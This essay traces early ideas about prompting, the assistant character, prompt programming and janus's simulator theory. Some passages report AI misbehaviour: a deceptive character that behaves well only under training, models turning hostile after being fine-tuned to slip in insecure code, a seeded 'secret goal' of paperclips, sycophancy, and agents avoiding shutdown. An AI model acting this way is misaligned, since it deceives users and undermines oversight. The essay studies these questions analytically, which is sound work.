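Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, argues in *the void* (2025) that this history left a gap at the centre of the assistant. The assistant described in Anthropic's prompt did not exist in 2021. A base model asked to continue a real politician's speech can use what it learned from that person's speeches. For the assistant, it had only a few adjectives and some sample conversations, and had to invent everything else. A template in Araoz's collection illustrates the difference.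 It is for talking to a famous person, and it has the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article where the chat preset has its adjectives, but nobody could have written such a paragraph about the assistant.

A commenter under *the void* compares the model's task to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer knows the xyzzy's planet, its climate and some of the xyzzy's usual sayings, but not how it would respond when another character asks about its favourite video games or teases it for being a silly old xyzzy. The writer has to invent an answer and build on it, and many different answers would fit. Gopher's searches and GPT-3's study guides look like inventions of this kind.

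Once chatbots existed, people wrote about them, and later models were trained on that writing. In Nostalgebraist's account, this filled part of the gap with whatever people happened to say about language models, including predictions that AI will turn against humanity. The worry is that a model inferring its character from clues will infer that it's in a story where the AI goes bad.

Models had related characters to work with, so the claim that the assistant character didn't exist needs some qualification. Marks and colleagues report that some of the internal features active when a model plays the assistant also respond to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional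 humans. The assistant was therefore a new combination of largely familiar parts. That would explain why Anthropic's models avoided harm without examples and why Gopher offered to look things up, as a human assistant would.

### Does later training fill the gap?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but thought Nostalgebraist had overestimated the effect of pessimistic writing about AI. Hubinger replied that such text changes a base model's predictions, but that later training far outweighs this effect. A follow-up comment describes a simplified case with only two possible characters, one good and one bad, where more writing about misaligned AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits.

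Two bits multiply the odds by four. If the good character starts out 100 times as likely as the bad one, the pessimistic writing reduces this to 25 times. Suppose later training then supplies 50 bits of evidence for the good character, which multiplies the odds by about a quadrillion. The original two bits no longer matter. (All these figures except the two bits are invented.)

Another commenter objected that many different characters could behave well throughout training, including a deceptive one, which is a serious gap in Hubinger's argument. If a bad character would give the same replies as the good one in every training conversation, those replies are no evidence for either. The odds stay at 25 to 1, and the original training text still makes a difference. Later training can have an overwhelming effect on the behaviour it tests and little effect on what the assistant does elsewhere.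 The calculation also assumes that training updates a model the way Bayes' rule would, which a third commenter doubted.

*Jan's shortform* contains a broader version of the objection. It describes the idea that base models simulate characters as very useful, but hard to apply to what later training does to them. The theory would still apply if training only made some existing characters more likely and others less, but reinforcement learning could also build habits that belong to no character in the original text.

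The commenters argued about sycophancy, a measurable tendency to flatter users or agree with them. One blamed it on reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people like. Another responded with a list of studies in which base models were already sycophantic and reinforcement learning added little. Someone else replied that developers had pursued user approval much harder since 2024, and that OpenAI had more or less confirmed that reinforcement learning caused a notorious case of flattery in ChatGPT. The first commenter concluded that training considerably increases some kinds of sycophancy in some models, and has little effect on others or even reduces them. Neither side's explanation therefore accounts for the assistant's whole personality.

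The gap may also be smaller in some assistants. One commenter thought it was less of a problem for Anthropic's Claude, partly because Anthropic trains Claude on written principles and has put thought into its character. A proposal posted under *the void* is to stop teaching assistants to think of themselves as next-token predictors. If the character is defined as whatever the model predicts, the model learns nothing about what to predict. The assistant in DeepMind's prompt describes itself this way, explaining that it is a large language model and predicts the next word from the words before it.

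### Anthropic's view in 2026

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described how much of the original picture they think remains. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. People who use Claude are then mainly interacting with that character. Training still has a large effect on this account, but it works by changing what the model expects the Assistant to be like.

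Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments. When researchers trained a model to slip insecure code into its answers to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The answers were the same in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Someone who slips insecure code into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request is only doing as asked. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would give those answers.

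Another of the researchers' examples shows a model taking a missing detail from fiction. They wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and Claude continued that the goal was "making paperclips". The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this isn't evidence that Claude had one. But they think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's later training encouraged the goal of making paperclips, which is a standard example in stories about AI takeover.

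Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They think the most important open question is whether an AI system could also pursue goals that don't belong to the Assistant or to any other character the model simulates. Anthropic also admits in *assistant axis* that it doesn't always know which characters the Assistant draws on.

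## In what sense a prompt is a program

In 2020 and 2021, people applied the term "prompt programming" to the two labels that got curie to translate French and also to the adjectives that described OpenAI's assistant. The labels work much like a function, since the user supplies a sentence and gets back its translation, while the adjectives are closer to a note telling an actor how to play a part.

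### Three versions of the claim

In Branwen's version, the weights are like a compiler that turns the prompt into the model that runs. This helps explain how one set of weights can do so many jobs, but it doesn't distinguish prompts that resemble programs from prompts that don't, because any input, even a shopping list, changes GPT-3's activations.

Reynolds and McDonell made a narrower claim, that parts of a prompt call functions the model has already learned. They called text that does this a signifier, and used "direct task specification" for a prompt that has signifiers but no solved examples. Such a prompt indicates which task to do without explaining how. The signifier can be the task's name, such as "translate", or a longer description, such as a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second grader. It can also be a layout, like the labels "French:" and "English:". Reynolds and McDonell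 compared a direct specification to a formula for an infinite sequence. "Translate French to English" covers every French phrase without listing any, just as the formula 2n covers every even number.

In the loosest sense, a prompt is a program because natural language takes the place of code. Reynolds and McDonell also held this view, writing that anyone fluent in a natural language could now be a programmer. Their claim is about who can instruct a computer, and it could be true even if prompts had none of the precision of code.

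### Which prompts behave like functions

A function takes an input and returns an output, and for most functions someone can check whether the output is right. The early prompts differ a lot on this point:

| Prompt | What the user inserts | How to judge the output | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and English labels | A French sentence | Compare it with a good translation | Function call |
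| Python sorting tutorial | A list of numbers | Check the order | Function call |
| "Let's think step by step" | A maths problem | Check the answer | Function call that leaves the method open |
| Expert Generator | A question | Depends on the question | Stage directions with blanks |
| Hemingway parody | Usually nothing | Taste | First page of a document |
| AI assistant preset | A message | Many replies would do | Description of a character |

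Translation and sorting fit the claim that a prompt is a program well. The Expert Generator is a mixed case. Like a program, its template has variables and a fixed order of steps, and it passes the expert's name from one step to a later one. But a function has to return something or fail, whereas the story would still make sense if the expert, such as John von Neumann, said nothing to the narrator.

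### Composition

Programmers build large functions out of small ones by passing the output of one to another. One of the two authors later showed that English phrases can combine this way, using a comment of the kind that describes a Python function. The function receives some integers, and its result is "the sum of the even numbers in the list." The phrase "the even numbers" picks out some of the list, and "the sum of" applies to whatever it picked out. For the list 3, 4, 7, 10, the even numbers are 4 and 10, and their sum is 14. In mathematical notation this is

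$$\text{sum}(\text{even}([3, 4, 7, 10])) = \text{sum}([4, 10]) = 14$$

The order matters, as it does in code. Adding up the list before checking for evenness would answer a different question, whether the total is even (it is 24, so yes). English is more forgiving in other ways, since dropping "in the list" would leave the comment about as clear.

This example shows that the description has parts that combine, but not that GPT-3 carries them out one after another. The most likely text after such a comment is Python code, so GPT-3 would translate the description into a program, and Python would do the adding. If the prompt asked for the total directly, GPT-3 would have to find the even numbers and add them within a single pass, and we couldn't tell from a correct answer how it had done so.

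### Loops and decisions

Programs also repeat steps and choose between them. In 2020, people mostly did this themselves, as Robertson did when he decided which number GPT-3 should add next. In *GPT is becoming a Turing machine* (2023), Jojic, Wang and Jojic got models in the GPT-3 family to do it with a single prompt.

One of their tasks was bubble sort, a method that compares neighbouring numbers, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until a full pass needs no swaps. The prompt contained one complete record of the method sorting 2, 3, 1, 5, with the list restated after every comparison and an explanation before each change. Given 0, 3, 8, 5, 6, the model wrote the same kind of record, sorted the list and correctly reported two swaps. The swap count is more impressive than the sorted list, because a model might well sort a short list without following the method. The prompt didn't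 fix the number of passes, so the model also had to determine from its own text when to stop.

A similar prompt for logic puzzles, which ask for the order of several objects from a few clues, raised accuracy from 32% to 76%. These are real loops, but sorting five numbers takes dozens of lines of text. Jojic and colleagues also warn that an accidental pattern in the example, such as items in alphabetical order, can easily mislead the model.

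### Debugging and randomness

A programmer can run code one line at a time to find where a value goes wrong. Branwen similarly used log probabilities to find where a completion went off course, but he couldn't learn why from them. Otherwise, he and others changed the wording and tried again. Marcus and Davis corrected GPT-3's answer about the jurors by deleting a space at the end of the prompt. Spaces can matter in Python too, but programmers can look up where in its published rules. Prompt writers had no rule from which to predict that this space would change the result of a subtraction.

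Reynolds and McDonell called natural language "indeterministic", which could refer to two different problems. One is that sampling gives different completions of the same prompt. This is the less serious problem, because a temperature of zero removes most of the variation, and many ordinary programs also use random numbers but have exact instructions for what to do with them. The more serious problem is that no rule specifies what the words of a prompt make the model do.

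### Do instructions have a fixed meaning?

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that replacing an instruction with a different one often didn't change the result, although it should if an instruction calls a function. They mainly tested whether models could decide if one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet."

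They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the two sentences, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no". Some templates gave a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Misleading templates asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long, and "null" templates added no words.

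The researchers tested the 235-million-parameter ALBERT, three sizes of Google's T5, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and T0 and T0++, which are versions of T5 trained on instructions. With a few solved examples, every model did about as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Several did worse with misleading instructions, but GPT-3, given 16 examples, showed no practical difference between misleading and proper ones. Its accuracy dropped below 50% only with the null templates, so it was not ignoring the added words.

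The examples weaken this evidence somewhat. If 16 solved items had already made the task clear, the model didn't need the instruction, and a wrong one could do little harm. For most of the smaller models, the researchers also trained the weights on the examples, so those results show how fast a model learns more than how it responds to a prompt. A test without examples would avoid both problems, but in that test GPT-3 and the other models without instruction training did barely better than chance, which left almost nothing to compare.

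Instruction training made that test possible. Without examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0++, trained on the most datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind. But it scored 78% when the prompt included the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was apparently still judging whether one sentence followed from the other.

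The answer words mattered much more than the instruction. With 32 examples, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a clear question answered with "cat" or "dog". This is nearly the reverse of a programming language, where the name of a function determines what runs and the programmer can choose almost any words for its output.

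This is the strongest evidence against treating prompts from that period as code. It's weaker evidence about assistants in 2026, which have had far more instruction training than T0++. Webson and Pavlick worried that a model that appears to follow instructions could mislead people more than one that plainly doesn't.

### Moving a prompt to another model

The same Python code should do the same thing on two computers because both run software written to the same definition of the language, but prompts have no such definition. EleutherAI found almost no correlation between how well a prompt worked on one model and on another, and the imitation Python tutorial that helped GPT-3 sort made no difference to davinci-002. Whether a prompt works therefore depends partly on the model, and a developer who changes models may have to rewrite it.

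### Adding the missing parts in code

One response was to let ordinary code handle whatever prompts did badly. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, a language for programs that mix prompt text with variables, loops and rules for the output. The paper's worked example is a version of the Expert Generator that asks for the circumference of the earth. When GPT-2 was given the opening, the experts it named included a physicist, "a man named David" and Mother Earth. Some completions ran on for a whole sentence, so the next line of the template no longer made sense.

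In LMQL, the programmer marks the expert's name as a variable and requires it to be at most three words long. The software enforces such rules by masking, which removes forbidden tokens before each choice. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

$$\frac{m_i\, p_i}{\sum_j m_j\, p_j}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.1 and everything else 0.7 (invented figures). If a rule allows only "yes" and "no", their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. The output is then always "yes" or "no", though it can still be the wrong answer.

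LMQL matched or slightly improved accuracy on the tasks tested, and it cut the cost of paid models by 26% to 85% because it needed fewer calls to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also present portability as an advantage. The programmer writes rules about words and the software converts them into each model's tokens, so the rules carry over between models. The English between the rules can still work on one model and fail on another.

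*Language Model Cascades* (2022) describes the combination mathematically. A cascade is a probabilistic program, which is a program whose variables take random values. In a cascade, those values are strings generated by a language model. A simple cascade has a question, a thought and an answer, and the model's probabilities determine how likely each set of the three is. The surrounding code can contain loops or procedures that call themselves. According to *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), this framework covers several techniques that researchers had invented separately, including scratchpads and the use of outside tools.

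In both systems, the prompt is one component of a program, and code with exact rules handles the control flow. This description fits the early evidence better than treating the whole prompt as a program.

### Prompts that a compiler writes

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) went further in *DSPy* and tried to remove the need to write prompts by hand. They compared writing prompts by trial and error to setting a neural network's weights by hand. In DSPy, a programmer writes a signature such as "question -> answer", which names the input and output, and chooses a module, such as one that makes the model reason before it answers. The programmer also supplies some training questions and a way to score the results.

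DSPy's compiler runs the program on the training questions and keeps records of the runs that score well. It can use these as solved examples in the final prompt, including intermediate steps that no person wrote. To use a different model, the programmer compiles the same program again. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 33% with a simple program to 82%, and the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rose from 9% to 47%. Some of this gain came from combining modules into better programs rather than from compiling the prompts.

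DSPy reverses Branwen's comparison. The source code is a few lines of Python, and the compiler produces a prompt for one model. People are not necessarily meant to edit that prompt. This handles the portability problem fairly well, but only for tasks whose results can be scored. Khattab and colleagues tested maths and factual questions, which have known answers. A programmer who wanted a good Tolkien parody would first have to write a function to score parodies.

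### Can a prompt make a model compute anything?

Branwen guessed in 2020 that GPT-3 with external memory was Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any procedure a computer can, given enough time and memory. Several later proofs support a version of his guess. He also pointed out that anyone who can program a system through its input can misuse it the same way.

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions, to a memory with no size limit. Without such a memory, a model that reads a limited amount of text and always picks the most likely token can compute only a limited range of things. A short piece of code fetched a prompt from the memory, gave it to the model, stored the values from the model's reply and fetched the next prompt.

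The prompts gave the model instructions for imitating a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any other computer's program. This one has 15 states and two symbols, which left only 29 cases to check, and the model got all of them right. Every longer computation repeats these cases, so the model can run any program. But in each case the model had to do little more than check whether a digit was 1 and choose which of two lines to copy. Other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable results from an "if-then-else" instruction, one of the most basic in programming.

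*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removed the separate memory and used the model's growing text instead, with one fixed prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did this with Meta's Llama 4. The model reads two symbols at the start of a string and adds one or two at the end, then the reading window moves forward by one symbol. If a rule turns AB into C, for instance, the string ABD becomes BDC. A set of 1,857 such rules is enough to run any program, and an automated search found a prompt that made Llama 4 follow every rule correctly. The proof requires a temperature of zero, fixed random seeds, a string that can grow without limit, and software to move the reading window.

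A proof by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, comes closest to making the prompt literally a program. They designed a single transformer, with a fixed set of weights, for which every computable function has a prompt. If $\varphi$ is the function, $\pi_\varphi$ its prompt and $x$ any input, then

$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

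Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, and "readout" extracts the answer from the generated text. Like a program, the prompt stays the same for every input, and it consists of coded instructions such as moving one cell left or jumping to another instruction if the current cell is 0. The model must write out its intermediate steps, since earlier work had proved that transformers of this kind can't even compute parity without them. But Qiu and colleagues built this transformer specifically to run such code, and they assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention. It was not trained on text and couldn't follow a request in English.

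Universality does not require training, so these results explain less about GPT-3 than they seem to. Lewandowski and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights were also universal once a codebook had been trained to translate symbols into and out of the network. An untrained network can't respond to "French:" and "English:", so universality can't be what made those labels work. The researchers say that training instead improves programmability, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the wanted behaviour. They conclude that when a model fails at a task, the prompt can in principle be at fault.

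Branwen made the same argument about GPT-3's failures. The proof doesn't fix the argument's weakness, because it guarantees that a prompt exists but not that anyone could find it or that it would be short enough to use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the theoretical results alongside models' continuing difficulty in tracking changing values, and suggests that a better prompt or better training data may fix the problem.

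### Software 3.0

The loosest version of the claim has become the most popular. On 17 June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and Tesla AI director, gave a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* summarises the talk's three eras of software: in Software 1.0 people write code, in 2.0 they train neural networks, and in 3.0 they prompt language models in plain language. Conffab's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) quotes him as saying, "LLMs are a new kind of computer, and you program them *in English*."

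Latent Space covered the talk under the heading "Prompts are now Programs" and traced the idea to Karpathy's earlier essay on Software 2.0 and his remark that English was the hottest new programming language. Branwen had drawn nearly the same three-way comparison in 2020. The comparison still describes well how people get computers to do things, but it doesn't imply that the work has become easy or that a prompt has the properties that make code dependable.

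Developers who put prompts into software may have to stress what kind of output they want, which they don't usually have to do with a function. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) describes such prompts as text with blanks that the software fills in when it runs. One example has blanks for a query and a list of search results, and ends with the instruction that the answer "MUST contain the url link only".

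*Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024), based on interviews with 20 developers, concludes that some prompts are programs, but that developing them differs from ordinary programming. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists some of the difficulties, including unrealistic expectations of the product and measures of success that keep changing. It also lists competing names for this kind of software, including "promptware", "prompt programs" and "AI chains". *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) still treats as research questions how to track changes to prompts, how to share them between projects, and how to connect generated output to the prompt that produced it. Programmers have had tools for doing the first two with code for decades.

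## Which simulator ideas were already present by 2021

A prompt can also resemble the opening situation of a simulation, which the model moves forward one token at a time. This view became well known in September 2022, when janus published the essay "Simulators". Most of the ideas behind it had already appeared across several texts by the end of 2021.

The essay's central claim is that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, a general rule for what comes next in any text. The characters, narrators and conversations that appear when the rule runs are simulacra. A simulacrum may want something, lie or be bad at maths, but these things need not be true of the model.

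janus compares the model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't learned the material, although they governed every movement of the student's pen. Another student might pass under the same laws. Likewise, when GPT-3 had John von Neumann stare silently at a maths question, it was the character who failed to answer, and a different prompt might have produced one who did. janus warns against pushing the comparison too far, and there is an obvious difference. A student's knowledge is in the student, while most of what a character knows comes from the model's weights.

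### Modelling the writer and the world

The idea that good prediction requires a model of people and of the world dates from August 2020 at the latest. Leo Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, pointed out that a language model can improve its predictions most easily by learning spelling and grammar. Once it has those, it can gain more by staying on topic, then by being logically consistent, and eventually only by knowing how people and things behave. "Having a model of human behavior helps you predict language better," Gao wrote. The limit is the entropy of text, the average surprise that remains even for a perfect predictor:

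$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

The late improvements barely change a model's score but greatly change what a reader sees. Gao estimated their size from the number of samples people discard. If a reader keeps one text in $N$, each $L$ tokens long, the model must improve by roughly $\log_2(N)/L$ bits per token to write that well every time. Branwen kept about one GPT-3 poem in five. For a hypothetical 100-token poem, the required improvement is only 0.023 bits per token.

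Reynolds and McDonell cited Gao's essay in February 2021 and applied the idea to prompts. They wrote that to predict how a passage continues, we would have to "model the intentions of its writer" and know about the things it mentions. A longer version on janus's blog addresses the objection that language might be simpler than the people who produce it, just as a network can learn tic-tac-toe from records of human games without learning anything about minds. It argues that tic-tac-toe is a closed game, whereas people use language to describe everything they can, including their own thoughts.

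This argument shows what a nearly perfect predictor would need, which may be far more than GPT-3 had. Gao said the assumption most likely to be wrong was that bigger models would have better world models, and thought GPT-3 itself wasn't good enough.

### From an average human to many authors

Gao expected a model's predictions to approximate what "the average human" thinks will happen next. The "superposition of authors" in Reynolds and McDonell's paper is a different idea. It is more useful for writing prompts because a prompt can make a physicist more likely than a conspiracy theorist as the author of the next line, but can't do much with an average of the two.

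Others had noticed this variety in July 2020. That month, Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues published short reactions from nine philosophers in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-3 "lacks a coherent identity or belief state across contexts" because many different people had written its training text. If the prompt introduces Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 continues as Sarah and praises science, but if it introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 continues as Bob and disparages it. *Regarding GPT-3's faculties*, a blog post from the same month, similarly observes that GPT-3 doesn't express "beliefs" as such and produces wildly different statements depending on the prompt.

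Writers also used the vocabulary of simulation. Reynolds and McDonell praised GPT-3's ability to "create simulations of well-known figures", and the machine in their Expert Generator story promises to "render a simulation of an expert". Branwen found that a heading announcing a new essay by Gwern Branwen was enough to produce "an uncanny simulacrum of myself". He probably wrote this in June 2020, since the passage leads into a remark about what the API offered in mid-June.

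Branwen's warning against typos also relied on the idea of an implied author. He wrote that GPT-3 might "infer the author is an idiot". The passage mentions a discovery from May 2021, so it is later than most of his advice, but Sabeti had already tested the idea with story prompts in July 2020.

### A situation that unfolds

In "Simulators", a prompt specifies a situation, and the model carries it forward in time. Reynolds and McDonell described metaprompts in similar language, as seeds that "unfold into a specific prompt" once the user adds a question.

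In their other paper from that month, Reynolds and McDonell called language models "multiverse generators" and applied the same idea to human imagination and to how people read fiction. The 2022 essay also lists human imagination among things that resemble a simulator.

The first paper also proposed using text-based games as tests. A tester could check whether the game world stays consistent, for example whether an object still exists after it is out of sight. This treats the text as a record of a world with a current state, which is close to the later simulator theory.

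The comparison with physics had also appeared by 2021, though only in passing. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that an exact theory of prompting would be as hard to find as the Hamiltonian of observable reality, which determines how a physical system changes over time. Their point was mainly about difficulty. The blog version adds that only "the time evolution operator for the entire system of reality" could have produced all the texts GPT-3 learned from, but says GPT-3 was approximating something narrower. In 2022 janus treated the model itself as the law that governs how text changes.

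### What was still missing

Reynolds and McDonell had no general terms for the model and the things it simulates. They came close to distinguishing the two when they advised users to imagine a human writer without mistaking GPT-3 for one. But in their paper, simulating a person was one of several techniques, an alternative to naming a task or giving examples. "Simulators" treats everything the model produces as simulation, including translations and quiz answers as well as a speech by Carl Sagan.

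David Chalmers, another contributor to the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, gave the clearest early version of the distinction. He wrote that GPT-3 "does not seem to have goals or preferences beyond completing text" and compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. He added that perhaps we should look for agency and consciousness in the systems GPT-3 drives. janus quotes this passage in "Simulators", and so doesn't claim to have invented the distinction.

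Chalmers's wording leaves open whether GPT-3 has the goal of completing text, and the 2022 essay argues that it doesn't. An agent that wanted to predict text well would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable subjects, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. GPT-3's training rewarded none of these behaviours. During training, GPT-3 predicted the next token of texts that people had already written, and the training software never added the model's predictions to those texts or scored their consequences. The model so had no opportunity to learn that influencing a text makes it easier to predict.

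"Simulators" also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own limit. janus derives it from the older orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal, and from the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. A better predictor doesn't have to simulate more intelligent characters, because it also gets better at predicting unintelligent ones. The thesis depends on the model having learned the objective that training rewarded, a condition janus states but doesn't prove.

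Gao had separated prediction from agency in 2020, but in a different way. "A world model alone does not an agent make," Gao wrote, and then explained how to build an agent from one. A program would prompt the model for a list of possible actions, prompt it again to estimate how many paperclips each sequence of actions would yield, and search for the best sequence. Gao's agent is a program built around the model and given a goal from outside. A simulacrum doesn't need such a program, because a story about a smuggler can already contain a character who makes plans.

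None of the 2021 texts on prompting explains how training on human feedback changes a simulator. "Simulators" mostly leaves this out as well, listing it as a question for later posts. When a commenter asked for more, janus pointed to a result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of a text, $r(x)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible outcome of training is

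$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this has the same form as Bayes' rule, so the trained model behaves like the original one with an extra piece of evidence in its prompt. But janus noted that developers used much weaker penalties, such as 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Suppose two replies start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second earns 0.01 more reward. At $\beta = 1$ the first remains about nine times as likely as the second, but at $\beta = 0.001$ the second becomes about 2,400 times as likely as the first. Training stops before it reaches this optimum, so the formula is only a rough guide to real assistants.

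### The cat that won't do the trick

Some early ideas pointed away from the simulator theory. When Branwen compared prompting to teaching a trick to a brilliant cat, he added that when the trick fails, "the problem is not that it can't but that it won't." The joke suggests a single creature with its own moods. In janus's account, the trick fails because the prompt has set up a text in which it is unlikely to happen, not because anyone refuses.

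Branwen's "runtime learning" is a more serious alternative because it treats GPT-3 as a learner. Like the simulacra in janus's later theory, the numbers that Branwen regarded as the real model are temporary and depend on the prompt. But Branwen was describing a new model fitted to a task, whereas a simulacrum is something that the text depicts.

"Simulators" also reports Branwen's later remark that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus objects that this assumes an actor behind the roles without evidence, but acknowledges in a footnote that Branwen's actual view turned out to be subtler.

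### The same people, or the same ideas?

janus was one of the two authors of the 2021 papers, and the blog version of the first refers to it as "my paper". Gao commented on drafts of "Simulators". This overlap makes it easy to read the whole theory back into the earlier work, so the dated wording is better evidence of who had which idea when.

That wording also shows that some ideas came from outside the group. The invented language Roish, which the blog version uses as an example, comes from Askell's contribution to the philosophers' collection, so janus had probably seen at least that part of the collection well before quoting Chalmers in 2022.

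A later preface to a printed collection of janus's posts gives a simpler account, in which janus was an amateur optics researcher who dropped optics for GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, began with AI Dungeon and spent hundreds of hours on the model. According to the preface, janus developed the idea of language models as simulators, and this framework helped produce prompting techniques such as the list-sorting prompt written as a Python tutorial.

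The published record has the opposite order, since the sorting prompt appeared in 2021 and the full theory in 2022. janus may well have thought in terms of simulation before writing the essay, but the preface is weak evidence for it because its author, an admirer who lived in janus's group house in 2023, only heard about the early experiments later. The same author also writes that training with human feedback later "foiled some of Janus's old frameworks."

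### Was it obvious to anyone who used GPT-3?

These similarities may show only that anyone who used a text predictor would have said much the same. A user who tries two prompts soon sees that the model has no fixed opinions, and Askell and Chalmers made similar points in July 2020, as did *Regarding GPT-3's faculties*. janus later said that "Simulators" mostly states obvious and uncontroversial things. One experienced user commented that the essay had at first seemed too obvious to be interesting, but that having names for the ideas made other people's mistakes easier to identify.

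This explanation fits the claims about many authors and careless prompts well, but it fits the claim about goals less well, because experienced users disagreed about whether GPT had goals. janus had met several people who thought GPT might want to generate text that would make its later predictions easier. Watching a model change character doesn't show whether they were right, because that depends on how training works.

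The word "simulator" was controversial. One critic of the essay gave the example of a web page that lists a hash, a code computed from a piece of text, followed by the text itself. Computing the hash is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. The person who made the page already had the text and only wrote the two in reverse order, so simulating that person doesn't help predict the text. The critic thought that much of what GPT-4 does is ordinary problem-solving of this kind and doesn't involve simulating any person or process.

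A defender replied that the critic had mistaken what was being simulated. On this reading, the text is the simulated world and the model supplies the rule for how the text changes, so the model needn't contain a working copy of the writer or the earth. This answers the objection but makes the basic claim much weaker. Anyone who understood how GPT-3 generated a completion already knew that a model repeatedly extends a text according to learned probabilities.
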